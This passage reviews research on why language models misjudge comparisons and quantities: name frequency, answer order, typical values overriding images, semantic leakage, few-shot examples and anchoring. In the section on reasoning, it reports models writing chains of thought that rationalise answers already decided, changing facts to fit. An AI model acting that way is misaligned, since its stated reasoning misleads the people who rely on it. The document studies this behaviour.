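Counting names in the training text avoids the problem with page views. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text, although Brazil is about 15 times larger, so a model that chose the more frequent name would get this comparison wrong.

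The researchers tested saved copies of the models from different points in training and used regression to find what best predicted their choices. At first the models mostly chose the name they had seen more often, then they chose by position, and finally by the true values. When comparing countries by area, the two smaller models never got past choosing by position. By the end of its main training, the 32B model chose the right country in both orders for 78 percent of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9 percent. For the other 13 percent, its choice depended on which country came first.

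Order still mattered more for some other attributes. When the same 32B model compared universities by number of students, it chose whichever name came first in both orders for 37 percent of pairs.

The early preference for frequent names is probably not entanglement. In the 32B model's first available copy, name frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the lesser item, such as the smaller country, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. This pattern is more consistent with a tendency to name familiar things than with an association between familiarity and large size.

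Chan and colleagues also tested whether frequency causes the shortcut by training small models of 163 million parameters from scratch. Models of this size didn't learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences that stated correct comparisons. The models learned the task when these sentences made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or about a million tokens in each of two passes through the data, but not at 0.01 percent. With ordinary text, even the fully trained models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. When the researchers instead selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the right method sooner. This is causal evidence, although selecting the text also changed its subject matter, for example by reducing the amount about American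 politics. The researchers have no such evidence for large models.

Preliminary tests also used the countries' populations and economic output to predict choices about area, but the best predictions did not need either. This is weak evidence against the idea that correlated attributes distort comparisons, because population is related to both frequency and area, so its own effect would be hard to see.

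### Whether reasoning removes the effects

A model that writes out both numbers before choosing should not need shortcuts. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by letting the three Qwen3 models write a chain of thought of up to 1,024 tokens. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the 8B and 32B models, the effects of all three cues became negligible on the balanced subset. In the 1.7B model, the effect of order shrank but remained decisive, and the effects of popularity and word association stayed about the same.

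Internal consistency still fell well short of 100 percent, and some of the written reasoning shows why. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to choose the shorter of two rivers, the Breg (49 km) and the Krka (73 km). When asked for the lengths directly, it had given 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which would make the Krka shorter. Its chain of thought instead used guesses of about 30 and 70 km. It also described the Krka as a popular tourist spot known for its waterfalls, and included the argument that longer rivers can have more waterfalls. The model correctly chose the Breg, but partly by associating length with the things that make a river famous.

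In many other cases, the model seemed to decide first and then produce numbers to match. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found similar behaviour in larger and closed models. They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", telling the models to think step by step. One answer should be yes and the other no, but models sometimes kept giving the same answer to both. They often changed the facts to fit, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

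| Model | Pairs with systematically contradictory answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, in the direction of a general bias toward yes or no on that kind of question, so these figures are not error rates. Because the bias is toward an answer word and has no clear connection with fame, the results do not measure entanglement. They show that a chain of thought can support an answer that something else determined, and that this was rare in the best reasoning models of early 2025.

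Reasoning may help less when the model has no facts to recall. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports position bias in economic choices by four small open models, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made the bias several times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it also strengthened the bias but reversed its direction. With reasoning, the same Qwen3 model lost nearly all of its order effect in the factual comparisons, where it could recall numbers that settled the question.

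### Newer and closed models

Nobody seems to have repeated the balanced test on the reasoning models released in 2026. The closest evidence on fame comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied how famous the three wrong options were.

Their main result is a strong negative correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen option, averaging −0.86 over 22 open models on one set of questions. But the wrong options in that set were all more famous than the right one, so any mistake meant choosing something more famous. Accuracy is more informative, and it hardly changed with the fame of the wrong options. Llama 3 8B was right 45.5 percent of the time when they were all more famous than the right answer, and 44.9 percent when they were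 all less famous.

Closed models seemed more sensitive to the fame of the wrong options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 67.3 percent with less famous wrong options and 58.7 percent with more famous ones. However, Abdallah and colleagues also report that, in the second condition, it picked one of the two most famous options 50.5 percent of the time. The right answer in that condition was always the least famous of the four, so the 58.7 and 50.5 percent shares cannot overlap. They add up to about 109 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

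Order still affects some 2026 models, at least on hard judgments that don't involve quantities. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a proposed experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. When models were right in only one order, it was often the one with the sound version first, which is evidence of a position effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66 percent of the time and right in both orders for 43 percent of pairs, but that difference alone doesn't show a position effect, since two independent attempts at 66 percent would both succeed about 44 percent of the time.

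The more recent Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9 percent of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that several models solved in both orders, so their figures overstate how much order matters on easier questions. Comparing two rivers is much easier than judging experimental design, and a current model may well get it right in both orders. The balanced test could check this and also measure the effect of fame. It needs only a model's answers, so it would work on closed models too.

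## Typical values that override the case in question

Some associations supply a number, unlike a river's fame, which can only bias a comparison with another river. The word "legs" often appears near "four", and a model that relies on this pairing may answer that a bird has four legs. Here the target concept is the number of legs on this particular animal, and the associated concept is the number that usually goes with legs. The usual number is a sensible guess when the model has no other information, but it distorts the answer when the model has learned that birds are different or has a picture of the animal.

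### Birds with four legs

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether language models knew everyday facts involving numbers. Its test, NumerSense, contains 1,131 sentences like "A bird usually has two legs", with the number hidden. The model ranks a dozen number words by how well they fill the gap, and the top-ranked word counts as its answer. Lin and colleagues also wrote versions with an added adjective that doesn't change the right number, such as "round" before "wheels", which brought the total to 3,145 sentences.

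| Model | Original sentences | All sentences, including those with an added adjective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 24.7% |
| BERT-Large | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, after training on 10,492 similar sentences | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| People without reference material | 89.7% | 88.3% |

BERT-Large's two scores imply that its accuracy on sentences with an added adjective was only about 21 percent. In one example, inserting "round" changed the model's answer from four to two.

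BERT-Large predicted that a bird usually has four legs. To find out whether the word "legs" was enough to produce this answer, Lin and colleagues replaced the animal with each of 1,000 random words. On average, BERT-Large gave "four" a probability of 39.3 percent, "two" 18.3 percent and "three" 10.1 percent. RoBERTa-Large ranked the numbers in the same order but gave "four" a lower probability, 20.8 percent. Both models also gave "four" the highest probability for wheels.

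So the rest of the sentence favours "four" whatever the subject is. This doesn't show that the models had learned how many legs birds have but failed to use it, because four is a fair guess for a random word. Testing that would require comparing BERT-Large's probability of "two" for "bird" with its average for random words, 18.3 percent. If the probability for "bird" were well above that average but still below the probability of "four", the model would have had some of the right information and given it too little weight.

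### When common statements replace rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed knowledge overshadowing as a general explanation for errors like this. One of their examples comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, it applied the condition "AI scientists" but not "female", and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones.

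Suppose a model learns from 500 statements about mammals and 20 about birds, all of the form "The number of legs on a sparrow is two". Only the animal's name distinguishes the prompts in the two sets. Because the shared words usually come before "four", the model learns to associate them with "four". The word "sparrow" should override this association, but if it has too little influence, the model answers "four", as it would to the shared words alone. This error can occur even when every statement in the training text is true, because the model combines the subject of one statement with the answer to another.

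Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate:

R = (share of rare questions that get the common answer) / (share of common questions that get the common answer)

If the model outputs "four" for 45 percent of birds and 90 percent of mammals, R is 0.5. Dividing by the mammal share accounts for models that haven't fully learned the common answer. R would be 1 if the animal's name made no difference.

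### Frequency, length and model size

In a second paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, related R to three quantities:

- The relative frequency P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. In the example, it is 500/20 = 25.
- The relative length L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. If every word is one token, "The number of legs on a sparrow is" has a relative length of 8.
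- The model size S is its number of parameters.

Their law states that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stay fixed:

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

The constants come from fitting the lines to data. Under this law, increasing the number of common statements per rare one from 2 to 20 raises R by as much as increasing it from 10 to 100.

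Zhang and colleagues found the law by training models on sequences of random tokens, which let them control frequency and length exactly. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Then they fine-tuned models on made-up facts in ordinary language, including the times and places of events. The law from the random sequences predicted R in these tests with an average relative error of 8 percent. For a true rate of 50 percent, this is an error of 4 percentage points.

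One test used many statements that 8 is less than 11 and a few that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. It suggests that the 9.11 mistake could happen without any association with dates or Bible verses, because a common fact about whole numbers displaces a rarer one about decimals. But the researchers created this imbalance themselves, so the test doesn't show that it causes the mistake in models trained on ordinary text.

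The 2024 paper's results for made-up events and their locations provide a worked example. In the table, a line through each model's rates at 10:1 and 100:1 predicts the two rates in between.

| Common to rare statements | Llama 2 7B, measured | Llama 2 7B, predicted | GPT-J 6B, measured | GPT-J 6B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% | – | 28.8% | – |
| 25:1 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
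| 50:1 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% | – | 76.0% | – |

For Llama 2, R rises by 23.2 points when P goes from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, 25 is about 40 percent of the way from 10 to 100, so the predicted rate at 25:1 is 51.2 + 0.4 × 23.2, or about 60 percent. The law fits Llama 2 well but fits GPT-J less well, because GPT-J's rate rises faster at high ratios. The law cannot hold at every ratio, since Llama 2's predicted rate would reach 100 percent at about 1,270:1.

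Reasonable guessing could produce some of the same pattern. The locations were arbitrary, so a model that hadn't retained the location of a rare event could only guess, and the common answer would be the best guess. In the training sets that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, there was one rare statement however many common ones there were, so the rise in errors probably doesn't come from seeing the rare fact less often. But the model could still be giving the common answer because it hasn't retained the rare one, rather than because the common answer overrides it.

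The evidence on length and size is weaker. For length in well-known chatbots, Zhang and colleagues give only one good example of a typical number replacing the right one. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box usually has an even chance of being alive. They asked GPT-4o about a version in which the cat was already dead. It correctly gave a 0 percent chance that the cat was alive when the question was short, but 50 percent when a long description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

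The claim that larger models make more of these errors depends largely on comparisons between different model families. Within the Pythia family, the 2024 paper reports an average rate of 77.3 percent for the smallest model and 82.1 percent for the largest, which is 17 times bigger, though at 100:1 the smallest had the higher rate. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also fine-tuned models of different sizes differently, adjusting GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after every example but the smaller Pythia and Phi models after every 16. This difference could account for some of the apparent effect of size.

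### Strengthening the ignored word

If a model has the right information but gives it too little weight, giving the neglected word more weight should improve its answers. Zhang and colleagues do this with contrastive decoding, which compares the model's probabilities for the full prompt with those for the same prompt with a word masked:

score = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | masked prompt)

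In this example, the masked word is "sparrow".

| Answer (invented figures) | Probability, full prompt | Probability, masked prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The model would normally answer "four" because that answer has the highest probability. Contrastive decoding picks "two" because "sparrow" makes that answer twice as likely. The method considers only answers at least 1 percent as likely as the top answer. Without this limit, an absurd answer whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.0004 would win with a score of 1.39, the natural log of its fourfold increase.

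The method first looks for the neglected word by masking one token at a time. For each token, it adds up the negative scores, which belong to answers that become more likely without the token. It then adds a bonus for plausible answers that appear only when the token is present. According to the 2025 paper, a positive total means that the token is overshadowed. This seems backwards, since only the bonus can make the total positive, and the bonus goes to tokens that do affect the answer.

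The 2024 paper tests an earlier version of this score and reports the results as F1, which combines the share of errors the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The abstract gives an F1 of up to 82 percent, which matches the result for Llama 2 7B on random sequences at 100:1. However, the model got about 96 percent of the rare questions wrong in that test, so a detector that flagged every rare question would have an F1 of about 98 percent. For Phi-2 at 50:1, the paper's detector did better than flagging everything, with an F1 of 84 percent compared with about 64 percent.

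Contrastive decoding itself has clearer benefits. The 2024 version cut error rates by 11 to 39 percent of their original values, with the largest cut from 23.1 to 14.0 percent. The 2025 version, CoDA, raised accuracy on all the tests. The table shows four of them.

| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8% → 41.9% | 31.3% → 42.5% |
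| Answering from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 8.5% → 26.8% | 12.6% → 27.7% |
| Dates of made-up events | 41.4% → 65.0% | 39.5% → 61.2% |
| Random sequences | 20.8% → 46.8% | 21.6% → 49.5% |

Written reasoning did not help with the dates. It lowered accuracy by 1 point for Llama 2 and 2.5 points for Mistral.

CoDA doesn't retrain the model, so it can only bring out information the model already has. Its success suggests that the models made many of the errors despite having the right information, which supports overshadowing over guesswork as the explanation. Both models still got more than half of the random sequences wrong, and they may never have learned some of those. Both models date from 2023, and none of these tests covers current models.

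### Counting legs in altered images

Models that accept images allow a better test, because the picture contains the right answer, so the model doesn't need to remember it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar things. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unaltered images.

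| Altered images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags with an extra or missing star or stripe | 9.3% |
| Chessboards with a missing or replaced piece | 26.3% |
| Game boards with an extra or missing row or column | 2.3% |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The average accuracy is 17.05 percent, but this includes the illusions, which had yes-or-no questions that guessing would get right about half the time. The average for the other six groups is 11.4 percent. For animals, 94 percent of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. Random miscounting would not produce that number so often. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

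Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each image. This strengthens the association without changing the count, much as the working test for entanglement does. Average accuracy fell from 17.05 to 12.56 percent. Repeating the test with an unrelated word would show how much of this drop comes from the distraction of any added text.

Telling the models not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. In a stronger intervention, Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 percent. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the normal number fell from 97 to 13 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 percent. Most of its new answers were also wrong, so the association can't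 have been its only problem.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than the earlier models on Vo and colleagues' images, scoring 30.7 percent overall and 84.7 percent on chess pieces, but only 4.8 percent on animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found a similar weakness with different images. GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2 percent on the originals to 15.1 percent on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.1 to 19.5 percent. Most of the errors matched the answer expected for the unaltered object.

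Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and recent open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about 554 pairs of images, such as a normal giraffe and one with five heads.

| | Normal images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
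| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not stated separately | 64.6% |

About 77 percent of the models' wrong answers on altered images were the usual number, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The pattern was similar when the models had to produce the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain it.

The newer models may be more accurate than those in Vo and colleagues' study because the alterations are easier to notice, rather than because the models are less biased. A giraffe with five heads, for example, is easier to notice than a dog with five legs. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these results. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. They did not report its effect for the two closed models.

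Models gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 percent of answers) than when there were extra parts (22 to 36 percent). Some of this difference may reflect sensible inference, because an animal with three visible legs in an ordinary photograph almost always has a fourth hidden behind the others, while nothing similar explains an extra head. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to prevent this inference by checking that the edited part was fully visible.

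The effect of model size is inconsistent. Larger models gave the usual number less often in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested. Vo and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-VL, where the share of such answers rose from 53 percent in the 7B model to 68 percent in the 72B model. The law of overshadowing predicts more errors in larger models, so the newer results count against applying it to images.

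### Whether the models see the extra leg

A model may give the usual number because it doesn't use the visual information about the extra leg, or because that information is unclear. To separate these explanations, Vo and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model in which a vision encoder turns the image into hidden states and a language model generates the answer. They trained a probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals.

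| Source of the judgment | Legs: four or five | Rectangles: four or five |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

For animals with an extra leg, the model almost always answered "four". Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. But the model also got a third of the rectangles wrong, although there is no usual number of rectangles. It therefore seems to have trouble turning visual information into a count, even without a misleading association.

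The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of image editing rather than legs, since Vo and colleagues made the five-legged animals by having an image generator edit the four-legged ones. Testing it on four-legged animals with an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture would help rule this out.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a model that answered that a six-fingered hand had five fingers. The paper found a direct path from the image, through features associated with a hand and the number five, to the answer "five". "Six" scored no higher than unrelated numbers like one and seven, and the paper found no sign of a feature for six objects. The association may therefore have made up for poor vision instead of overriding a correct count.

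Experiments that make the subject harder to recognise give more direct evidence that recognition affects the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts the model had to count, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, and average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent. For animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half of the body, so accuracy could also have improved because there was less of the picture to search.

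The level of detail in the image can also affect the answer. *BaseRSI* (2026) tests a way of improving a vision-language model by changing its instructions and its view of the image. It includes two of Vo and colleagues' animals, one of which is a wolf with five legs. The base model received the wolf as 84 image tokens, with 36 covering the legs. With new instructions alone, it still answered "four" in all three runs, but it answered "five" in all seven runs when it also received a closer view of 2,124 tokens. However, Vo and colleagues found that image resolution made little difference overall, so poor detail probably explains only some of the errors.

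Several closed models also answered the leg-count question for the two animals, at a total of seven reasoning-effort settings with three runs each. All 21 runs gave "two" for the bird, which had three legs. For the wolf, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs, and the other 18 runs gave "four". There are only two images, and *BaseRSI* presents them as cases where its own method helps, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

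Training models to count helps with some images. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22 and 35 percent, depending on the model and training method. The gains on logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent, so the models had not learned a general habit of counting what was in the picture.

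## Unrelated words and numbers in the prompt that shift the answer

The usual number of legs, a river's fame and a city's population are all facts about the subject of the question. Words and numbers in the prompt about other things can also shift a model's answer, by widely varying amounts. In a test from late 2026, a small open model almost copied numbers that the prompt described as random, while the answers of two of the newest closed models shifted only a little.

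### Words that leak into the answer

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it chose eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. They call it semantic leakage when unrelated content in the prompt shows up in the model's output. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak. After a sentence about a woman who got cold feet before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

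To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. The control prompt is "His favorite food is", and the test prompt puts "He likes koalas" in front of it. Software then scores how similar each continuation is in meaning to the word "koalas". The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the continuation of the test prompt is the more similar one, with ties counting as half:

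leak rate = 100 × (pairs where the test continuation is closer + ½ × ties) / all pairs

If the koalas had no influence, the two continuations would differ only by chance, and each would be closer to the concept half the time, giving a leak rate of 50 percent. At 75 percent, the test continuation is closer three times as often as the control. The leak rate doesn't measure how much closer it is, so a continuation only slightly closer to the concept counts as much as one that mentions eucalyptus leaves.

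Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts and ran them on 13 models at four randomness settings. They measured similarity in three ways. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3% | 68.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 64.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 72.6% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
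| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 65.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.1% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

Every model leaked by every measure. Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the versions without that training. The GPT models seem to leak more than the Llama models only when similarity is measured with OpenAI's own embeddings, so the difference may come from the embeddings. GPT-4's leak rate ranges from 61 to 84 percent depending on the method, so leak rates are comparable only within a column.

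A low leak rate can also be a sign of a weak model. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 720 prompts about colours. The smallest model leaked least, at 61 percent by either of two measures. But it often wrote the same continuation whatever the colour was, such as a tree in the yard after a sentence about a black, green, brown or orange house, because it ignored the first sentence altogether rather than recognising that the colour was irrelevant. The 3B model leaked most, mainly because it tended to repeat words from the prompt. Some of that repetition was legitimate but still counted as leakage, as when a prompt says a house has just been painted green and the model writes that someone saw a green house.

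### Leakage between people

Eucalyptus leaves are an odd answer but not a wrong one, since nobody can know a stranger's favourite food. The model may be inferring too much about a person from the fact that they like koalas. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's tastes are not evidence of Michael's, so the leak rate should fall to 50 percent if leakage comes from building a profile of one person.

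Leakage stayed well above 50 percent in all nine models, and four of them leaked more when the people were different. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Chen and colleagues conclude that a concept only has to be present in the prompt to steer what the model writes.

They found the same with gender stereotypes. In one condition, a person of unknown gender shopped at a place such as a flower shop, and in the other, the person only walked past. Walking past places and things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent. Averaged over all the concepts, including those associated with men, walking past had 73 percent of the effect of taking part.

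These results count strongly against the profile explanation, but leakage could still be a reasonable way to continue a text. Neighbouring sentences are usually connected, so a story that opens with koalas is likely to come back to them. Smilga similarly suggests that leakage may help keep a text coherent. This would justify a koala-themed continuation of a story about Michael, but not a different answer to a factual question about him.

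The control prompts that Chen and colleagues print omit the first sentence, although their description mentions a generic version with "animals" in place of "koalas". The generic version would be a better control because it would show whether mentioning koalas in particular shifts the answer, or whether any sentence about animals does.

Gonen and colleagues suggest that leakage may also cause factual mistakes, through the same overshadowing that makes a common fact replace a rare one. Their prompts can't show this because the continuations have no correct answer, so testing it requires questions that have one, such as questions about quantities.

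### Example answers about other places

People often show a model a few solved examples before asking their own question, a technique called few-shot prompting. Takagi and colleagues used it to test whether numbers about other places affect the answer. One of their prompts gives the areas of Anaheim, Saanen, Yazd and Gdynia, which are all between 120 and 135, and then asks for the area of Sapporo. Sapporo covers about 1,121 square kilometres.

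They asked 1,000 questions about each of six attributes, such as birth year, elevation and population. They then calculated the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the true value. This correlation would be zero if the examples had no influence, but it was positive in all four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models they tested, and it grew with the number of examples. It was higher in the smaller models.

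Takagi and colleagues also looked for the shift inside the models. They gave each model eight examples and recorded the hidden state at the question mark that ends the final question, just before the model answers. They then used a probe for the attribute to read a value from this state at each layer.

In the Llama models, the correlation between the value in the hidden state and the average of the examples rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. In the Qwen models, the correlation dropped at first, then rose more slowly and had a second peak near the end. In both families, the value correlated more strongly with the examples than with the model's final answer, and this gap was wider in the larger models. So the larger models' hidden states reflect the scale of the examples, but their answers seem to depend on it less. This evidence is correlational, because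 the experiment did not change the hidden states to see whether the answers changed too.

The examples that Takagi and colleagues call irrelevant contain some relevant information. Their question about Sapporo doesn't give a unit, so the correct answer could be 1,121 (square kilometres) or 433 (square miles). An example that gives Anaheim's area as 131 shows that the unit is square kilometres, because Anaheim covers about 51 square miles. The examples also suggest what kind of place the questions are about, which helps a model that doesn't know the answer.

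An invented case shows how much they should matter. A model recalls that a town is 300 metres above sea level, give or take 50 metres. The example towns average 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. If the town comes from the same group as the examples and both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate gives the examples a weight of

50² / (50² + 200²) ≈ 0.06

and the estimate falls from 300 to 288 metres. If the model's memory is only good to within 200 metres, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 200 metres. A model that knows less should therefore move more, which could explain why the smaller models did.

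Takagi and colleagues controlled for the true value but not for whether the model gives that value when the prompt contains no examples. Repeating the test on facts where it does would show whether the examples distort its answers.

### Anchoring

In a typical anchoring experiment, people first say whether a quantity is higher or lower than an arbitrary number and then estimate the quantity. Their estimates move toward the number even though it gives no information about the quantity. *Anchors in the Machine* describes several experiments that found similar shifts in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

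Studies have found conflicting results on whether stronger models resist anchors, as Jhang (2026) summarises in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in models that reason, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the models wrote out their reasoning or were told to ignore the anchor.

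A model's confidence may explain some of the disagreement. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models resist anchors when they are confidently wrong but remain susceptible when they are unsure, even if they are accurate. Being unsure would justify giving weight to the example answers in Takagi and colleagues' experiment, but not to a random number.

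Jhang's own experiment covers some of the newest models. It uses 50 factual questions, each with a high anchor of 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor of the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt describes the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. In the other, the prompt attributes the same number to a "reliable reference source". Comparing the two conditions shows whether the model distinguishes evidence from noise.

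The strength of anchoring is

index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors make no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers are as far apart as the anchors. For example, if the true value is 1,200, the anchors are 1,800 and 800. A model that answers 1,300 after the high anchor and 1,100 after the low one has an index of ln(1.18) / ln(2.25) ≈ 0.21.

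GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices for random anchors, and a planned statistical test found no clear anchoring in Sonnet. Jhang did not run that test on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash because they answered too many of the questions correctly in a trial run. An anchor is unlikely to shift an answer that a model can recall, so these questions may miss anchoring that would appear on harder ones.

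Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95. Its answers after a high anchor were typically 2.15 times its answers after a low one, and the high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones, so the model came close to repeating the anchor.

Even that may not have made its answers less accurate. Both anchors are near the truth, so a model whose own guess is ten times too high would improve by moving toward either one. The index measures how easily a number sways the model, and determining whether accuracy suffers would require comparing its answers with the true values.

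### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once and averaging the guesses. Jhang tested a similar method on models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, and its direct answer was 2 percent. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

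For random anchors, the method helped one open model and hurt another.

| Model | Index, one estimate | Index, five estimates | Typical ratio of answers, high to low anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | 2.15 → 1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | 1.03 → 1.17 |

Jhang presents these figures as descriptive because no test of either change was planned in advance for these models. The test planned in advance for Sonnet 5.5 found no clear change.

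The method also had mixed effects on other biases. In one experiment, models were told that an event had happened and then estimated how likely it was, so the sensible answer was close to 100 percent. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100 and Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer. Across 45 planned tests, the only effect that clearly exceeded the smallest size Jhang considered important was the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error.

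A follow-up on probability problems suggests why the method can backfire. When Jhang asked for weights as well as estimates, errors rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the rise came almost entirely from the request for weights, which changed the estimates themselves.

The order in which a model writes its estimates may also affect their accuracy. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, the average error on probability problems rose from 10.9 points with a single estimate to 19.3 points with five unordered ones. It fell to 7.3 points when the model first committed to one estimate and then listed five in ascending order. Each condition had only four problems, so this is weak evidence. But the five estimates in a reply are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

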